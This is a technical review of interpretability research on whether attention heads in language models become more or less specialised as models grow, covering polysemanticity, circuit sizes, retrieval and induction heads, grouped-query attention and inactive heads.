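$$\text{average jobs per head}=\frac{J\,m}{H}$$

Suppose a model with 1,000 heads does 2,000 jobs and uses two heads for each. Each head then does four jobs on average. A larger model with 5,000 heads, also using two per job, would average two jobs per head if it did 5,000 jobs and eight if it did 20,000. The average would also rise if the larger model used more heads for each job. Without some count of the jobs, the number of heads therefore isn't enough to show whether heads become more specialised as models grow.

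### The claim that polysemanticity rises with scale

*Interpreting Transformers Through Attention Head Intervention* (Kadem and Zheng, 2026) reviews research that removes or alters heads. Kadem and Zheng write that polysemanticity appears to increase with scale, meaning that larger models put more functions into each head, but they cite no evidence for this. The same passage cites two works on related points, but neither compares heads in language models of different sizes. *Toy Models of Superposition* concerns features in small artificial networks, and the 2023 research on head 1.4 concerns a single head in a four-layer model.

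However, *Inferring Functionality of Attention Heads from their Parameters* (2024) checks each head's weights for 20 relations in four categories (algorithmic, knowledge, linguistic and translation) and finds that some heads implement relations from more than one category.

| Model | Share of classified heads with several categories |
|---|---|
| GPT-2 XL | 38% |
| Phi-2 | 29% |
| Pythia-6.9B | 20% |
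| Pythia-12B | 20% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 11% |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 11% |

The share generally falls as models get larger, with Llama-3.1-8B as the acknowledged exception. But in both families with two sizes, the smaller and larger models have the same share. The decline appears only between families, which differ in design and training data as well as size.

The method also captures only part of what heads do. It misses any job outside its list of relations, and most of the heads it could classify were in the middle and upper layers. It also counts two unrelated jobs as one category if they fall in the same category. These figures give reason to doubt that polysemanticity must rise with scale, but they don't show that it falls.

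### How many heads do identifiable work

Xu (2026), in *Spectral Probe-Circuits*, reports that 17% to 19% of heads do identifiable specialised work across an eightfold range of model sizes. This would mean the number of specialised heads grows roughly in proportion to the total.

Xu first ranks the heads by how much their output varies. For each head, Xu collects the outputs at one position in 2,000 test sequences and finds the singular values $\sigma_i$ of the resulting matrix. The head's participation ratio is

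$$\text{PR}=\exp\Big(-\sum_i p_i\ln p_i\Big),\qquad p_i=\frac{\sigma_i^2}{\sum_j\sigma_j^2}$$

A head that always writes along the same direction scores 1, and one that writes equally along 20 directions scores 20. Xu adds up these scores over training, which favours heads whose output stays varied.

Xu then labels the top-ranked heads by which of six targets they attend to: the token after an earlier copy of the current token (induction), the earlier copy itself, the previous token, the few tokens before that, the current token or the first token. To get a label, a head must give the target at least 30 times as much attention as a typical other position. In a 256-token sequence, that threshold is only 10% to 12% of the head's attention.

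| Model | Total heads | Heads examined | Heads labelled | Share of all heads | Share without first-token heads |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2-style model, 124M | 144 | 30 | 28 | 19.4% | 19.4% |
| Pythia-160M | 144 | 30 | 27 | 18.8% | about 15% |
| Pythia-410M | 384 | 80 | 65 | 16.9% | about 12% |

The stable share depends heavily on the cut-off. Xu examined only the top-ranked heads, about 21% of the heads in each model, so the share could not have been higher than about 21%. The finding is that 81% to 93% of these top-ranked heads fit one of the six labels. Xu justifies the cut-off on the grounds that the ranking scores level off after 16% to 21% of the heads, but the cap still makes the match between models less surprising.

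The largest of the three models in this count is also only just over three times the size of the smallest. The eightfold range starts from a 51-million-parameter model that is not part of the count.

The first-token label is also a problem, because heads that attend to the first token are often inactive. The last column of the table excludes these heads, and the share then falls with model size instead of staying constant. If Xu had labelled every head instead of only the top-ranked ones, more than 70% of the heads in Pythia-410M would have received the first-token label alone.

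A second count gave similar figures for two of the models. Xu compared the attention each head gives to the induction target with the attention given to random targets. About 18% of heads in Pythia-160M and Pythia-410M were above the noise level, but the share was 26% in Pythia-1B, 5% in OLMo-1B and 27% in OLMoE, a mixture-of-experts model that uses about 1 billion of its 7 billion parameters for each token. Xu concludes that the constant share holds within one family and range of sizes, not for transformers generally. This count covers only induction, so its agreement with the first count, which covered six patterns, may be a coincidence.

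The unlabelled heads may be specialised in ways the test can't detect. For example, none of the six labels describes copy suppression. A labelled head may also do other jobs. Kissane and colleagues estimated that at least 90% of heads do several tasks in GPT-2 Small, which has the same number of layers and heads as the smallest model in Xu's table.

Xu also describes heads with several strong patterns as common in larger models, but it is unclear whether this supports Kadem and Zheng. Xu's example is head 11.14 in Pythia-410M, which attends most strongly to the first token but also performs induction. Removing it halved the model's accuracy on induction. The head may attend to the first token only when induction isn't needed, in which case it has one job. Xu also does not report how the number of such heads changes with model size.

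### The size of a circuit

The number of labelled heads grew with the model, but Xu found that the circuit for a single capability stayed between 3 and 11 heads. The evidence comes mainly from induction. The induction circuit consists of every head that gives the induction target at least 50 times as much attention as other positions, except in the smallest model, where Xu removed the six top-ranked heads.

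| Model | Induction heads | Total heads | Share | Accuracy before and after removal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2-style model, 124M | 3–6 | 144 | 2–4% | 16.1%, 0.9% |
| Pythia-410M | 11 | 384 | 2.9% | 3.7%, 0% |
| Pythia-1B | 3 | 128 | 2.3% | 4.1%, 0.3% |
| OLMo-1B | 3 | 256 | 1.2% | 1.0%, 0.05% |
| OLMoE | 4 | 256 | 1.6% | 4.8%, 0% |

Xu concludes that the circuit does not grow in proportion to the number of heads. In the Pythia family, however, the larger model has fewer heads, and the circuit makes up a similar share of the heads in both models. The circuit's size also depends on the threshold. In Pythia-1B, lowering the threshold from 50 to 10 increases the circuit from 3 heads to 11, and also removing the extra heads eliminates the few correct answers that remained after the first 3 were removed.

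The models did poorly on this test even before any heads were removed, which weakens the evidence from removing them. OLMo-1B got only 20 of the 2,000 sequences right before the removal and one afterwards. In OLMoE, removing random heads from the same layers also lowered accuracy, from 4.8% to 1.3%.

Induction was spread across more heads in Pythia-410M than in the 124-million-parameter model, but the strongest of them had a much weaker preference for the induction target. When Xu removed only the six top-ranked heads from Pythia-410M, accuracy fell by 43%, compared with 95% in the smaller model. Searching only for the clearest specialists can therefore miss more of a circuit in a larger model.

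Tasks seem to involve more components as models grow. Tigges, Hanna and colleagues (2024), in *LLM Circuit Analyses Are Consistent Across Training and Scale*, studied four tasks in Pythia models with 70 million to 2.8 billion parameters. For each task, they looked for the smallest circuit that preserved at least 80% of the model's performance. The number of heads and MLP blocks in the circuit rose with model size, with correlations of 0.6 for choosing pronouns, 0.72 for both name completion and subject-verb agreement, and 0.9 for the greater-than task. With at most six model sizes, only the correlation of 0.9 would pass a standard significance test.

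A circuit can include more components and still be a smaller part of the model. Bayat Makou and colleagues found that the share of connections in their sequence-repeating circuits fell from about 30% in Pythia-70M to about 3% in Pythia-1.4B. Between these models, the number of heads and MLP blocks rises from 54 to 408. The number of possible connections grows roughly with the square of that number, so it rises about 57-fold, and the circuit in Pythia-1.4B probably has about five times as many connections as the one in Pythia-70M.

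### Retrieval heads

Retrieval heads copy information from anywhere in a long text into the model's answer. Wu, Wang and colleagues (2024) counted them in *Retrieval Head Mechanistically Explains Long-Context Factuality* by hiding a sentence in an unrelated text and asking the model a question about it. A head counts as copying a token if, when the model produces that token, the head attends most to the same token in the hidden sentence. A head's retrieval score is the share of the sentence's tokens that it copies.

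In models with 6 to 34 billion parameters, about 3% to 6% of heads had a retrieval score above 0.1, although the total number of heads varied widely. If this holds more generally, the number of retrieval heads grows with the total number of heads. Removing the 50 highest-scoring heads reduced performance far more than removing 50 random ones.

The number of strongest retrieval heads varied more between models. A version of Llama-2-7B had 12 heads that copied at least part of the hidden sentence in every test, while Yi-6B, a model of similar size, had 36. Size alone therefore doesn't determine how retrieval is divided among heads.

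The share of heads used for retrieval can also change with design and training. *Head Dimension Matters in Language Models for Long-Context Retrieval* (2026) uses the same threshold and reports a larger share in models with wider heads. In a comparison of 600-million-parameter models, the share rose from 4.2% to 7.3% after further training on 8 billion tokens. Several published models could therefore have similar shares because their developers made similar choices, rather than because of a general law.

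More recent studies mostly confirm that strong retrieval heads are few and tend to be in later layers. *HydraHead* (Tan, Chen and colleagues, 2026) reports this for Qwen3-1.7B, and *Full Attention Strikes Back* (2026) for two 30-billion-parameter versions of Qwen3. *Identifying Crucial Attention Heads for Multilingual Language Models* (2026) describes a related type of head in models with 32 and 42 billion parameters. It displays the 50 highest-scoring heads in each model, which shows where they are but not whether the share of such heads changes with model size.

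### Induction and function-vector heads

A type of head can become more or less important as models grow, even if its share of heads stays the same. Yin and Steinhardt compared the effects of removing function-vector heads and removing induction heads in 12 models. In the smallest, Pythia-70M, both removals had a similar effect on learning from examples. As models grew, removing function-vector heads did increasingly more damage than removing induction heads. Olsson and colleagues had earlier cautioned that their evidence for the importance of induction heads was weaker in larger models, where it was mainly correlational.

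Yin and Steinhardt removed the same percentage of heads from each model, so they removed more heads from larger models. Two percent is about one head in Pythia-70M but 20 in Pythia-6.9B. Removing a single head may also be too little to separate the two mechanisms, which could contribute to the similar effects in the smallest model.

The heads' scores did not follow the same trend as the effects of removing them. Induction scores were similar across model sizes, and function-vector scores were not clearly related to size. The highest function-vector scores were in Pythia-1B and Pythia-1.4B, whose heads are unusually wide for models of their size. Pythia-2.8B, where function vectors failed to restore accuracy, has narrower heads. The paper suggests that head width relative to model size predicts the strength of function-vector heads better than model size alone. Llama 2 7B has low scores despite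 its 128-dimensional heads, which the paper suggests may reflect other differences in design.

The amount of training also matters. In the Pythia models, induction heads appeared around step 1,000, while function-vector scores began to rise around step 16,000 and kept rising until training ended at step 143,000. Many of the function-vector heads were induction heads earlier in training. A model trained for longer might therefore have stronger function-vector heads, whatever its size.

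### The same circuit in different models

Merullo and colleagues found all the parts of GPT-2 Small's name-completion circuit in GPT-2 Medium, but one part behaved differently. In GPT-2 Small, the negative mover heads attend to all the names and lower their logits, including the correct name's. In GPT-2 Medium, the negative mover head, 19.1, attends only to the second mention of the repeated name, which is the wrong answer.

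Head 19.1 is helpful because it lowers the wrong name's logit without lowering the correct one's. It had the largest effect of any head on the difference between the two logits. Merullo and colleagues suggest that the larger model's head may be capable of more sophisticated behaviour.

Copy suppression might explain the behaviour in both GPT-2 models, since its effect depends on what earlier layers have predicted. Tigges and colleagues found that in Pythia models, both names are already likely before the copy-suppression heads act, and the heads mainly suppress the repeated one. This happens even in Pythia-160M, which is close in size to GPT-2 Small, so the difference between the two GPT-2 models may not be due to size.

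As models grow, the overall method for a task seems to change less than the individual heads that carry it out. Tigges and colleagues found name movers, copy-suppression heads and inhibition heads in the name-completion circuits of Pythia models from 160 million to 2.8 billion parameters. Only the Pythia-160M circuit lacked duplicate-token heads. The researchers caution that harder tasks may allow a wider range of methods.

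In another case, a role became more general in a larger model. Rivière and Trott compared heads that help determine the meaning of ambiguous words in Pythia-14M and Pythia-410M. The larger model's heads worked much better when the informative word moved or changed its part of speech. This fits the prediction that more heads allow better specialisation. But removing the smaller model's heads reduced performance about 30 times as much as removing the larger model's. Pythia-410M has 16 times as many heads, so several of them may do overlapping work.

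### Grouped-query attention

GPT-2 and Pythia use standard multi-head attention, in which each head has its own queries, keys and values. Many recent models use grouped-query attention instead, in which several heads have separate queries but share one set of keys and values. This saves memory because the model stores the keys and values of every earlier token while it generates text.

If head $h$ belongs to group $g$, its two circuits are

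$$\text{QK}_h=(W_Q^h)^T W_K^g,\qquad \text{OV}_h=W_O^h\,W_V^g$$

Heads in the same group can attend to different tokens because their queries differ. But they compare those queries with the same keys and read the same information from any token they attend to. Each head can then write that information differently. In Qwen2.5-1.5B, each layer has 12 query heads and two sets of keys and values, so six heads share each set.

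Grouping heads could make them more alike. *Inferring Functionality of Attention Heads from their Parameters* reports that heads in the same group in Llama 3.1 often implement the same relations, or that one head promotes what another suppresses.

Venkatesh (2026) argues in *Architecture, Not Scale* that grouped-query attention also concentrates circuits in fewer heads. Venkatesh compared three Pythia models (standard attention) with three Qwen2.5 models (grouped-query attention) by counting how many heads had to be removed, starting with the most important, to cause an 80% loss on a task.

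| Model | Name completion | Induction | Recalling facts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-160M | 5 | more than 20 | 135 |
| Pythia-1.4B | 2 | 22 | 50 |
| Pythia-6.9B | 3 | 28 | 93 |
| Qwen2.5-0.5B | 1 | 2 | 1 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 1 | 6 | 1 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 1 | 6 | 1 |

The last column uses facts that every model in the same family can recall. When Venkatesh instead tested each Pythia model on all the facts it could recall, the number fell from 135 to 36 to 4 as the models grew. The choice of facts can therefore reverse the apparent effect of model size.

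The difference between the families is large, but part of it may come from what Venkatesh removed. Removing one shared set of keys and values disables every head that uses it, which in Qwen2.5-1.5B is half the heads in a layer. Removing one head from Pythia-1.4B disables only a sixteenth of the heads in a layer. A fairer comparison would remove groups of the same size from both models.

A single point of failure also need not be a specialised circuit. In Qwen2.5-1.5B and Qwen2.5-7B, the most important head for both name completion and factual recall was in layer 0, the first layer, where damage could disrupt the processing of almost any text. Venkatesh found that removing heads elsewhere did little harm, which shows that location matters, but did not test whether removing the layer-0 heads also harmed unrelated tasks.

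### An abrupt change in factual recall

Factual recall changed sharply between the two smallest Qwen2.5 models. Venkatesh removed all the attention heads in layer 0 and measured how much accuracy fell:

| Model | Location of the most important head | Loss of accuracy without layer-0 heads |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-0.5B | Layer 4 | 36.4% |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | Layer 0 | 97.2% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | Layer 0 | 92.8% |

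Venkatesh calls this a phase transition, in which factual recall depends on a single bottleneck above a critical model size. The circuit clearly moved, but it's less clear that it became more concentrated. For Qwen2.5-0.5B, the results table lists one removal as enough to break factual recall, while the text gives eight in one place and one in another.

Three sizes are also too few to tell whether the change between 0.5 and 1.5 billion parameters is sudden or gradual. The larger model has more layers but fewer query heads in each, so size was not the only difference. Training several versions of each model would show whether the most important head is always in the same layer.

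Venkatesh acknowledges that Pythia and Qwen2.5 differ in training data, tokenizer and training method as well as attention. Such differences can matter even among models of similar size. In *Pattern Selectivity is Not Task-Causal Structure*, Xu (2026) compared three models with about 1 billion active parameters on four tasks. In OLMoE, removing previous-token heads had the strongest effect on three of the tasks, but this did not hold in the other two models. To isolate the effect of grouped-query attention, researchers would need to train otherwise identical models with and without it.

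### Inactive heads in the largest models

*Why do LLMs attend to the first token?* (2025) makes the broadest comparison within one model family. It uses 170 prompts to measure how often heads in Llama 3.1 are inactive, based on the share of heads that give more than 80% of their attention to the first token.

| Model | Total heads | Share attending mostly to the first token | Approximate number of other heads |
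|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 1,024 | 46% | 550 |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 5,120 | 73% | 1,360 |
| Llama-3.1-405B | 16,128 | 78% | 3,500 |

The number of heads rises almost sixteenfold, but the number that attend mostly to other tokens rises only about sixfold. This could mean that larger models have more specialised heads that are rarely needed. One head in Gemma 7B, for example, attends sharply to the previous token when it is an apostrophe and otherwise attends to the first token. A larger model might have many such heads, which would appear inactive in most prompts.

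Another explanation is that inactive heads limit how much information attention mixes between tokens, since too much mixing can make the tokens' vectors hard to tell apart. A head that attends to the first token limits mixing because it adds very little to the residual stream. *Why do LLMs attend to the first token?* argues that larger models need more of this protection. Among small models of the same size, those trained on longer texts also developed stronger attention to the first token. An increase in inactive heads therefore doesn't show that the remaining heads are more specialised.

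### What this allows one to say about frontier models

The most detailed methods have covered the smallest models, at least in studies that examined many heads or compared several sizes.

| What researchers measured | Largest model |
|---|---|
| The range of jobs done by every head | GPT-2 Small, 124 million parameters |
| The effect of removing heads from a circuit | Qwen2.5-7B |
| The share of retrieval heads | Yi-34B |
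| Relations encoded in heads' weights | Llama-3.1-70B |
| Attention to the first token | Llama-3.1-405B |

Frontier models very probably have induction and retrieval heads, because researchers have found them in capable models of many sizes and families. They probably also have many heads that are inactive on most text. But neither these points nor Luger and colleagues' hand-picked examples from Claude Haiku 3.5 can show how many jobs each head does.

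Exact head counts are even harder to generalise. Induction uses a circuit of 3 to 11 heads in models with up to 1 billion active parameters, but writing software or proving a theorem may not take a similar number. Familiar methods also explain less in large models. Venkatesh cites 2023 research on Chinchilla, a 70-billion-parameter Google DeepMind model, in which standard techniques located the important components but only partly explained what they did.

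The design of recent models adds to the uncertainty because, when heads share keys and values, the number of query heads overstates how many can work independently. Llama 3.1 would suit a direct test of how heads change with model size, since its three models have similar designs and training, and its weights are public. Researchers could take a random sample of heads from each model and use the same method to count how many jobs each head does. They could include rare kinds of text, which might activate usually inactive heads.
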